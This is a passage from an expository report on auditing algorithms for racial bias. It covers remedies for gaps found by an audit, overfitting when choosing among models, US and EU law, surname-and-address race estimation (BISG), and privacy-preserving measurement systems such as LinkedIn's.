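Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all collection of the data. They point out that many state and local health records omitted race during the COVID-19 pandemic, which at first hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Leaving a group out of the data can therefore harm it, as can including it. Whether an audit is worth the risk depends largely on who controls the data and whether anyone will act on the result, and both vary greatly between organisations.

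### Four ways to reduce the risk

The simplest safeguard is to keep the data for less time, so that less can be stolen or subpoenaed. Deletion has to run automatically on a schedule, because the CMS officials given 54 minutes to comply could hardly have reviewed millions of records first, and an organisation that destroys data after learning of a subpoena may be committing a crime. Short retention, like Article 4a's deletion rule, makes audits harder to repeat. It also does little for hospitals, which usually keep race in the patient's permanent record.

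Legislators could instead forbid anyone to reuse the data. US census law now limits the use of individual answers to statistics, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that litigants could not obtain such data even through a court. Audit data have no comparable federal protection. The self-test privilege keeps a lender's results out of ECOA cases, but it was not designed to stop an immigration or criminal investigation. The Medicaid litigation suggests that a useful ban should have no general exception for law enforcement and should expressly override other statutes that require agencies to share data. Congress could still suspend the ban, as it suspended census confidentiality in 1942. But a ban would help, because repealing a statute takes a public vote, whereas CMS reversed its policy without telling the states or patients.

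Community oversight addresses more of the harm to groups. Andrus and Villeneuve consider letting members of the affected groups help govern the data. First Nations in Canada have developed principles for doing this, known as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession of information about their communities. A hospital could set up a panel of patients to help choose the categories and the measure of fairness, and require its approval for any new use of the data. The panel could stop the data from drifting into other uses if it had the power to refuse requests, not just advise on them. It could not defy a court order, and it is not obvious who could speak for everyone recorded as Asian.

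Not collecting the data is the only sure way to avoid losing control of them, but other records can still reveal a person's ethnicity or religion. In the Pennsylvania case, the EEOC sought to identify staff connected with Jewish studies and Jewish organisations, which an employer can do without asking about religion. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that someone can use country of birth, language or a list of contacts to infer an attribute that was never collected. An employer that doesn't ask about ethnicity still has applicants' names and addresses, from which it could guess, and the applicants lose the chance of an audit.

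The case for not asking is strongest where people could lose their liberty or their home if their answers were exposed, and where the organisation cannot keep the answers separate from names and addresses. It is also strong where the organisation does not know what it would change if it found a gap between groups, because the people who answered would then face the risk of a breach or a subpoena without any benefit.

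## How far an audit finding may change the model

An audit does little good unless someone acts on it, but using race data to correct a model goes beyond measuring it. An organisation that finds a gap between groups can fix a faulty target or input, switch to another model, use race to train a new one, or set a separate cut-off for each group.

| Remedy | Race data needed | Who works with the data | Does a person's race affect their own result? |
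|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the target or an input | A sample, to find the fault and check the repair | Auditors | No |
| Choose among models built without race | A sample, to compare the models | Auditors, who can give engineers group totals | No |
| Use race in training only | The race of people in the training data | Engineers or their training software | Possibly, if the model infers it |
| Separate cut-offs by group | The race of everyone the model scores | Whoever applies the cut-off | Yes |

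### Repairing the target or an input

Obermeyer and colleagues used this remedy when they trained a care-management model to predict illness instead of cost. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar change to models trained on US tax data. Researchers reduced the models' unequal effects by income, without new data, by predicting how much money a tax audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had committed fraud. The same method could work for race.

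Auditors need race data to find a fault in the model and to confirm that a repair worked, but developers can make the repair without it. A good test of a repair is whether it would make sense to someone who had never seen the results by race. Changing the model to predict illness instead of spending passes this test because illness is a better measure of medical need. Trying thirty prediction targets and keeping the one with the smallest racial gap fails because the developers would be choosing the target by its racial results.

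Better inputs can be expensive to collect, but Black, Koepke and colleagues point out that these inputs may also make the model more accurate overall, in which case they could pay for themselves.

### Choosing among models built without race

If no single fault explains the gap, developers can build many models that don't use race as an input and pick one that is about as accurate as the original but has a smaller gap. Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, let an independent monitor try this. According to Black, Koepke and colleagues, the monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor then tested every subset of the model's inputs and varied the training settings.

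The search for alternative models found several with smaller gaps. The monitor counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make Upstart's models unacceptably less accurate. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

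A company can therefore defeat this remedy by defining "equally good" so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the longer law review version of the same argument, Black et al. (2024) want companies to justify both their measure of performance and the margin within which they count models as equally good.

Switching models changes some people's results. The company may refuse an applicant it would have approved under the old model, and it will have chosen the new model partly for its results by race. But two applicants with identical inputs still get identical scores, whatever their race.

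### When audit data become training data

Choosing between models can also make the audit unreliable. Suppose a lender builds 20 models, and in the long run each would approve 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The true gap is 10 percentage points for every model, so none is better than the others. The lender tests them all on the same 1,000 applicants from each group. The standard error, which measures how much a gap typically varies by chance, is:

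√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Some models will look better than they are, and the lender will pick the one that looks best. If the models' chance errors are unrelated, the winner's measured gap will depend on how many models the lender tries:

| Models compared | Average gap measured for the winner | Its true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10 points |
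| 5 | 7.4 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 5.9 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 10 points |

A lender that uses audit results to choose among 20 models could report cutting the gap by about 40% when the true gap had not changed. It has fitted its choice to the answers of these particular applicants, much as training fits a model to its data. Real models often make similar decisions, so their errors are related and the false improvement is usually smaller.

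The lender can limit the problem by reserving a second sample and using it only after choosing a model. On 1,000 new applicants from each group, the chosen model's measured gap would average 10 points again. If the lender dislikes that result and tries another model on the same sample, the sample gradually becomes part of the selection too. A compliance team that repeatedly rejects models creates this risk even if the engineers never see anyone's race.

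A reserve also uses up scarce data. If the lender has 1,000 applicants from each group in total and reserves half, the margin of error on the final check grows from about 4.3 points to 6.1. For small groups, an organisation may have to choose between a wider search and a trustworthy final result.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, demonstrated the problem with Boston mortgage data. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and tested each on ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the largest average gap, at 20.1%, about twice that of the others. On one split, however, its gap was only 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender that had tested only on that split would have picked the type with the largest average gap. The researchers recommend that developers register their fairness tests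 in advance and document every analysis they run.

Laufer and colleagues show that, without limits on a model's complexity, someone can nearly always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no gap between groups on another. A lending rule, for example, could approve only the people who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. Such a rule would be useless for new applicants, so the researchers argue that good figures on existing data cannot by themselves prove that a fairer model is available.

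Even a properly reserved sample usually comes from the same place and period as the rest of the data. When Black, Gillis and Hall developed models in one part of Boston and applied them in another, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. The organisation therefore has to keep checking the model while it is in use, which requires collecting new answers about race.

Searching for longer brings diminishing returns. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a company stop retraining when:

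value of reducing the gap by one point × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of one more model

If a model costs $500 to train and the company values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it should stop training new models once it expects the next one to gain less than 0.05 points. The company cannot know the expected gain exactly, so the researchers calculate an upper limit that is very likely to hold. In their tests on credit and housing data, each extra model gained only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The limit applies only to repeating one training procedure, so a new target or better inputs might still help much more.

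### Using race in training only

Developers can go further and use race to train a model that makes predictions without it. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model can still treat people differently by group, as a hiring model in their simulation did by rewarding long hair.

They also tested the idea on real applications to a US master's programme in computer science, to which they added artificial discrimination against women. When they corrected the model, five women lost their places. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, explains how this can happen. The correction favours applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women can therefore harm a woman who wants to study machine learning.

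Later work has mostly supported the argument. Lipton and colleagues conjectured that models corrected in this way implicitly estimate the missing attribute. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) reports that other researchers have since proved this for models that make yes-or-no or other categorical decisions. Some methods estimate the attribute explicitly. For example, to correct a model that isn't given group membership, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a second model to calculate P(A = *a* | X = *x*), the probability that a person with inputs *x* belongs to group *a*.

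Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues looked for the same effect inside neural networks in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, while pushing them with varying force to give equal results across groups, such as men and women. They then tried to identify each person's group from the network's internal calculations. In 71 of 72 experiments, this became easier as they pushed harder for equality, and the result was statistically significant in 62. In one case they could identify gender with 98% accuracy.

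They also built a network that explicitly estimated gender and adjusted its decisions accordingly. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the ordinary corrected networks. They could also identify people who would have received a favourable decision if their apparent gender had been different.

Gender is much easier to see in a photograph than race is in a loan application, so a lending model might reconstruct race less accurately. It could still do harm, because weak proxies make the model more likely to reward or penalise the wrong people, as happened in the hair example.

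The main defense of using race in training is that developers may have no alternative if the law forbids them to use it at prediction or if nobody knows the race of new applicants. Some methods instead try to remove information about group membership from the data that the model uses internally. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect these methods to show the same problem, but they did not test them, and they note that such methods typically reduce accuracy more. The evidence therefore does not rule out every use of race in training, but auditors should check who gains and loses within each group, as well as whether the group averages have moved closer together.

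### Separate cut-offs by group

An organisation that sets a separate cut-off for each group openly treats the groups differently, which a corrected model may do indirectly. Lipton and colleagues prefer separate cut-offs, partly for their accuracy. They also preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place to a lower-scoring woman because of her hair or her subfield.

The method requires knowing each person's group when making the decision. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) points out that the method therefore cannot be used where that information is unavailable or the law forbids its use. It also cannot be combined with a firewall, because whoever applies the cut-off must know the person's group.

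If cut-offs differ by race, the organisation also has to choose one for people who decline to give their race, so declining can change their result. Others may have a reason to misreport their race if they learn which group has the lower cut-off. If the organisation has promised that neither answering nor declining will affect anyone's result, it cannot use separate cut-offs without breaking that promise.

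### What US law allows

Before 1991, some public employment offices ranked job seekers against others of their own race, a practice known as race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, even to reduce a disparity. Lending law has no such specific ban, but ECOA's general ban on treating applicants differently by race leaves little room for separate cut-offs.

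*Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, concerned a less direct correction. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam whose results would have left no Black candidates eligible for the vacancies. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well, most of them white, sued and won. The Court held that an employer may not take such a step because of race unless it has a strong basis in evidence to believe that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. It added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

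An employer that changes its model before scoring the next applicants faces less legal risk than one that throws out results people have already earned. It is less clear how far this timing protects the use of race in training. Training takes place before anyone applies, like the design of a test, but the finished model may still infer applicants' race and use it to score them. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that the correction methods they studied would probably violate US law in many situations.

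In the other major case, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in university admissions. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the ruling does not stop developers from choosing among race-blind models by comparing their results across racial groups. The Court objected to using race in decisions about individuals, and developers who compare models do not decide anyone's case by race. The researchers accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

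They also argue that the case was decided under the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which does not directly bind private companies. This argument is weaker for organisations that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. The Court applied the constitutional standard to Harvard, a private university, because it accepts federal funds.

A critic could answer that choosing a model for its racial results is still a racial choice, even if the model is neutral. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) raises a similar problem with universities that use postcode, high school and parental income to achieve racial diversity. Fagan finds no clear legal test for such proxies and proposes one that compares an algorithm with the available alternatives. Black, Koepke and colleagues want companies to search for those alternatives. Fagan would leave that burden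 on plaintiffs, provided they can get the data to test the model.

Federal agencies now put much less pressure on companies to search for less discriminatory models. The CFPB was telling lenders to do so in 2024, but its 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. The CFPB's changes face a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The agencies' changes also make correction riskier under *Ricci*, at least in lending, because an organisation has trouble showing that it feared disparate-impact liability if the law no longer imposes any.

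### What European law allows

In EU law, Article 4a expressly permits both finding and correcting bias, so a developer that meets its conditions could use ethnicity data to choose between models or to train one. Lohaus and colleagues write that EU discrimination law also gives organisations more latitude than US law to remedy indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

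Article 4a is a poor basis for using separate cut-offs for each ethnic group. The organisation has to delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias, but separate cut-offs would require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system ran. Article 4a is also only an exception to data protection rules, so an applicant who is turned down for a job because of a correction could still bring a discrimination claim.

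### Should audit data be for measurement only?

Under a strict rule, auditors could report a gap, but nobody could use the race data to choose or train a replacement. People can easily understand this rule, and an organisation can enforce it by keeping the data away from engineers. The rule also keeps the audit independent, because nobody can tune a model to the audit data. It avoids the harm to atypical group members that Lipton and colleagues identified, and in the United States it reduces the risk of a lawsuit over race-conscious correction.

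The strongest objection to a rule that makes a lender ignore audit findings is that people bear the risks of giving their data and may get nothing in return. Such a rule is hard to defend when the lender has two equally accurate models and knows that one refuses far fewer qualified Black applicants. A US lender that finds a probable violation in a self-test must already take corrective action. In the European hiring survey, job seekers were slightly more willing to share data for both developing and evaluating software than for evaluating it alone.

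In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend that developers first train with all relevant variables, including sensitive ones. They argue that leaving variables out can make a model less fair between subgroups. They argue mainly on conceptual grounds, and they do not answer the legal objections or explain how to protect the people whose data developers would use.

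A strict limit on changing the model after an audit makes most sense where the organisation cannot protect the data or has told people that it will only measure. The limit should still let developers fix a bad target or input, since they can do this without knowing anyone's race. Elsewhere, it also seems reasonable to use the answers to choose among race-blind models, if the notice says so in advance. The organisation should split the answers when it collects them, use one part to compare models and the other for a final check, and keep both from the engineers. Using race in training needs a stronger justification and separate permission, because the people who answered would be helping to build a model whose effects on individuals are much harder to predict.

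## Measuring group differences without a stored record of each person's race

An organisation that cannot ask people about race, or prefers not to, can still estimate how its model treats different groups by inferring race from surnames and addresses. This is cheap but introduces errors. An organisation that does ask can use cryptography so that nobody keeps the answers in readable form. Some companies combine the two methods.

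### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, which the Census Bureau publishes, and updates it using the place where the person lives. The formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

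Here *r* is a racial group, *s* a surname and *g* a place. P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group who live in the place.

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 8 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 other Americans. The probability that this person is Black is:

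0.3 × 8 ÷ (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.4 ÷ 3.1 = 77%

When Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates a person's race from their surname and address, the address can outweigh the surname. In an invented example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), BISG gives someone called Washington in one Puerto Rican postcode a 90.5% chance of being Hispanic, although most Americans with that surname are Black.

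US regulators have used the method for lending. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains that the agency needed to estimate race because most lenders outside the mortgage business are not allowed to ask about it. The agency checked its estimates against the race that lenders had recorded for mortgage applicants.

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live, which is not quite true. For example, Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. Researchers have also found that BISG's estimates are less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census data are old.

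### How errors change the measured gap

An auditor can label each person with their most likely group and then calculate error rates as usual. In the earlier worked example, the model flagged 90% of the sick patients in group A and 60% of those in group B. If 30% of the patients labelled B really belong to A, and the model flags them at A's usual rate, group B's measured sensitivity is:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

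The gap appears to be 21 percentage points instead of 30, even if every patient labelled A really belongs to A.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) examines audits of advertising platforms in which an outside auditor has to infer people's race. The auditor buys a pair of adverts, aims them at the same audience at the same time, and compares who sees each one. In simulations, errors in the inferred attributes made the auditor miss real differences, especially when the sample or the difference was small. The researchers could detect more of these differences by measuring the error rates on people whose race was known and adjusting the results for those errors.

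Errors can also exaggerate a gap. BISG most confidently identifies Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a model works badly in those neighbourhoods, the people labelled Black will have worse results than Black people in general. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated disparities and sometimes overstated them. Inferred race could still help show the direction of the disparities in that study.

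### Weighting by probability

An auditor can avoid labels by counting each person partly in every group. The estimated rate for group B is:

Σ *b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ Σ *b*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is the probability that person *i* belongs to B, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model flagged that person and 0 if it did not. Suppose four sick patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model flags all but the first. Group B's estimated sensitivity is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 2.0, or 55%.

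This estimate can still be wrong, even if every probability is correct. Chen, Kallus and colleagues worked out the bias in 2019. For group B's rate, it is:

bias = −E[Cov(B, Y | Z)] ÷ P(B)

Z is a person's surname and place, and people who share both form a cell. B is 1 for true members of the group, and Y is 1 for people the model flagged. Within a cell, the covariance is negative if the model flags true members less often than it flags the other people. E averages over the cells, and P(B) is the group's share of everyone measured.

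Suppose surnames and addresses give no information about race, so that half the sick patients in every cell belong to B. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.075, and dividing by 0.5 gives a bias of 15 percentage points. The estimated sensitivity is then 75% for both groups, so the estimated gap is zero.

The bias can run the other way if people in the two groups who live in the same place have the opposite difference. In this example, the auditor uses only the district:

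| Sick patients flagged | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| District 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Both districts | 66% | 74% |

The model does better for group B than for group A in each district, but most of group B live where it does badly for everyone. The weighted estimates are 63% for group B and 77% for group A, so the gap appears to be 14 points when it is really 8.

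The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) recommends checking calibration rather than how often the most likely label is right. Estimates that are accurate for most people can still distort the measured gap if their errors tend to go in one direction.

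Larger samples do not remove this kind of bias. In simulations based on US census data, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty in BISG generally added little to the random variation in the estimated disparity. A large audit can therefore produce a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate.

### Tax audits without race data

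The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits taxpayers by checking their individual returns, but it does not collect data on their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless showed that the IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others.

The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, roughly 781,000 of which the IRS had selected for ordinary audits. They estimated the chance that each main filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

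The first estimate was the weighted one described above. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. For the second, the researchers fitted a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probabilities and compared the line's values at 0% and 100%. This method overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

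Checking the conditions required some real data on race, so Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held in this sample, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

| | Weighted estimate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in audit rates, all taxpayers | 0.81 percentage points | 1.34 percentage points |
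| Black rate compared with non-Black rate | 2.9 times | 4.7 times |

The 95% confidence interval for the first gap is only 0.81 to 0.82 points, although the true gap could be more than 50% larger. The researchers also tried a method that makes fewer assumptions, but its range was too wide to show which group faced more audits.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. The IRS selected most of these returns automatically, without using race, but it aimed to find people who had claimed too much in credits and gave less weight to other unpaid tax.

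To test alternatives, the researchers used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. If the IRS had looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. The largest sums involved people who underreported business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Audits of business income cost more, but the change would have uncovered more unpaid tax overall. As with the care-management score, choosing a different target could reduce the disparity without using anyone's race to make decisions.

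The first version of the study appeared in January 2023. That September, the IRS commissioner, Werfel (2023), told Congress that internal research had confirmed the general findings. He said the agency would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on certain credits and had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had begun to reduce these audits. According to a letter the Treasury Department (2024) published in September 2024, the IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns and now selected the most productive cases as the filing season went on.

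Werfel expected to need several months after the 2024 filing season to measure the effect of these process changes. Even so, the study led an agency that held no race data to investigate and change how it selected people.

### Whether guessing respects people's choice

The race estimates did not affect the taxpayers' own tax bills, and the published results did not identify anyone. Many taxpayers might have agreed to have their race estimated, but nobody asked their permission or gave them a chance to refuse.

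The weighted method avoids assigning each person to a single group, which is an advantage for people whose most likely group is wrong. But a file that gives someone a 98% chance of being Black is about as sensitive as one that records the person as Black, and the person usually cannot see or correct the estimate.

Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*, a report by a non-profit coalition that includes Apple, treats misclassification as a harm in itself. LinkedIn rejected a method of inferring members' race from their stated affiliations, partly because it did not want to assign anyone a race. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, members can opt out of LinkedIn's current measurements in their privacy settings.

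An organisation that has never asked people their race can make a reasonable case for inferring it if it tells them, lets them opt out, publishes only group results and deletes the estimates. The case is much weaker when someone has already declined to answer, because an estimate gives the organisation much of what that person chose to withhold. It would be better to count that person as unknown, unless the notice clearly said that refusal would lead to an estimate.

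### Splitting an answer into shares

Secure computation lets two organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* describes one method, which splits each answer into two masked numbers called shares.

Suppose a job applicant's answer is 1 if they belong to group B and 0 otherwise. A trusted outside body picks a random mask, adds it to the answer to make one share, and subtracts it from the answer to make the other. If the answer is 1 and the mask is 7, the shares are 8 and −6. The employer keeps one share and the outside body keeps the other. Averaging the two shares gives back the answer, since (8 − 6) ÷ 2 = 1.

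The two organisations can count group members without averaging any one person's shares:

| Applicant | Answer | Mask | Employer's share | Outside body's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Total | 2 | | 16 | −12 |

Each organisation adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The totals are 16 and −12, and their average is 2, so two of the three applicants belong to group B. The outside body holds the same share, −3, for the second and third applicants, although they gave different answers.

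Shares made with ordinary arithmetic can reveal the answer. If the masks run from 0 to 9, for example, a share of 10 must mean that the answer is 1. Real systems avoid this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then wrap round to 0, the first applicant's shares become 8 and 5. Their sum, 13, wraps round to 2, and half of that is the answer, 1. If every mask is equally likely, every share is equally likely too, whatever the answer.

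The method fails if the two organisations combine their files, because they can then recover every answer.

### LinkedIn's system

Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a system that LinkedIn uses to test how its ranking software treats US members of different races. It involves two teams, one responsible for fairness testing and one that runs the product. The test proceeds as follows:

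1. LinkedIn invites US members to state their race and ethnicity, and about 6% have done so. These volunteers are too few and too untypical to test most products. LinkedIn tried correcting for this, but the corrected figures showed the right direction of bias without reliably showing its size.
2. The testing team uses BISG to estimate each member's chance of belonging to each of six groups, based on surname and postcode area.
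3. The team randomises the voluntary answers before combining them with the estimates. Each answer has a 5.26% chance of changing to another category, so nobody who later recovers an entry can be sure it is true. The team also slightly lowers probabilities above 82.5%, which makes it harder to tell the answers from the estimates.
4. Each team encrypts its list of member numbers with its own key, and the other team encrypts the list again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member on both lists ends up with the same scrambled number. The testing team uses these numbers to match the records and then deletes them.
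5. The product team encrypts each member's results with a method that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The testing team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them. The product team then decrypts only the group figures.
6. The teams delete the data on individual members and the encryption keys, and keep only the group results.

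Calculating a rate requires division, which the encryption method cannot do. The testers therefore multiply the numerator and denominator by the same random number before sending them for decryption. If the true figures are 30 and 50 and the random number is 7, the product team sees 210 and 350. It can work out the rate, 60%, but not the original totals.

LinkedIn checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data covering 40,000 searches with known answers. All nine results were within 0.0003 of the true values. This is good evidence that the encryption does not distort the arithmetic, but the check did not test whether the race estimates are right.

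LinkedIn checked the estimates against members' voluntary answers. Adding first names barely helped. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the usual combination of surname and location. However, the members who volunteered answers may not be representative. In an earlier LinkedIn analysis, about 35% of White members who had answered the survey held senior roles, while the new system's estimate for White members in general was 23%.

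Osoba and colleagues report results for two live products. In one, which ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places. In the other, which recommends items to members, they found no significant differences in quality between the six groups.

These results are mildly reassuring. LinkedIn looks for confidence intervals that do not overlap, which is a demanding standard because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between groups is statistically significant. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the race estimates. Members whose surname and address suggest no particular group count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured differences towards zero.

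In the recommendation test, every group's quality score was below 80% of the score for the product's full test data. The researchers think this is probably because they had to exclude members outside the United States and those in some states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may be sound for the people included but may not apply to everyone who uses the product.

The system was also expensive to build. Testing the exchanges between the two teams cost at least ten times as much as testing similar software run by one team.

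### Other ways to divide the work

LinkedIn's two teams belong to the same company, whereas the 2026 hiring protocol designed by He and colleagues gives one role to an independent organisation, such as a research centre or non-profit. After learning the outcome of an application, a candidate follows a link to that organisation's website and chooses whether to answer a demographic question. The organisation splits the answer into shares, sends one to the employer and deletes the original.

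If the candidate declines, the organisation still sends a share, made from a dummy value that the calculation later ignores. The employer therefore cannot tell who answered. Job seekers in the survey described earlier preferred split storage to anonymisation alone. Hiding refusals may also reassure people who fear that declining will count against them.

Because candidates consent, the protocol does not have to rely on Article 4a, which bans access by other parties. Candidates do have to trust the independent organisation, which briefly sees their answers. The design also depends on both sides following the rules and not combining their shares.

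He and colleagues tested the calculations on 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job offers on a European recruitment platform. The whole process took about 46 minutes, fast enough for regular monitoring. But the platform used only age and gender, which it already held, and acted as the independent organisation itself, so the trial did not test whether candidates would share their ethnicity or whether a suitable independent organisation would take part.

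Airbnb, Meta and Apple have each divided the work differently:

| System | Source of the race or demographic data | Who takes part | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Surname, postcode and some voluntary answers | Two LinkedIn teams | Encryption, randomised answers, deletion |
| Hiring protocol | Candidates' voluntary answers | Employer and independent organisation | Secret shares, dummy shares |
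| Airbnb | Race as others perceive it from names and photos | Airbnb and a research partner | Encryption, grouping of similar records |
| Meta | Surname and address | Meta and outside facilitators | Secure computation, noise in group totals |
| Apple | Users who opt in | Users' phones and Apple | Analysis on phones, noise, 90-day limit |

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts accept guests of some races less often. Perceived race suits this question better than self-reported race because hosts react to the name and photo they see. To protect guests' privacy, Airbnb makes sure each record resembles several others and that similar records do not all share the same sensitive value.

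After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta introduced a system that estimates the racial make-up of the people who see an advert for housing, jobs or credit, and uses that estimate to adjust who sees it next. Meta works with group estimates, but using them to change results goes beyond evaluation. Imana and colleagues could not tell from Meta's publications whether the system allows for errors in BISG.

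Apple's scheme covers people who add a driving licence or other state identity card to their iPhone. Users could choose to share data to help Apple and the state authorities find out whether the process worked less well for some groups. Their phones did part of the analysis, so Apple did not have to gather all the raw data in one place. Apple kept the data for 90 days. Partnership on AI supported these choices, but the experts it consulted warned that protecting privacy does not by itself address the harms of collecting demographic data or of biased software.

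### Adding noise to the results

Even when nobody sees the individual answers, published group totals can reveal them, as in the earlier example of monthly reports. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. For every possible set of results S, a method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ *e*^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

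The number ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.05, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.05. At ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.65. If an organisation releases several results about the same people, the values of ε add up, so ten releases at 0.5 together give a guarantee no stronger than one release at 5.

A common method adds noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε to each count. In the worked example, the model flagged 60 of group B's sick patients and missed 40. At ε = 0.5, the noise moves each count by about 2, which makes little difference. At ε = 0.05, it moves each count by about 20. If the flagged count rises by 20 and the missed count falls by 20, the reported sensitivity is 80% instead of 60%. With ten times as many patients, the same noise would raise it only to 62%.

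Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured this trade-off by simulating audits of two models. One model predicted whether people released from prison would reoffend, and the other predicted who had public health insurance. An audit of 1,000 people needed an ε of about 0.5 to be reliable. With more than 5,000 people, an ε of 0.05 was enough.

These thresholds refer to the whole sample, so they are not safe minimums for each group. If only 50 of 1,000 people belong to a group, noise that barely affects the majority's result could obscure that group's result. The right threshold also depends on how common the outcome is and how large a gap the auditor needs to detect.

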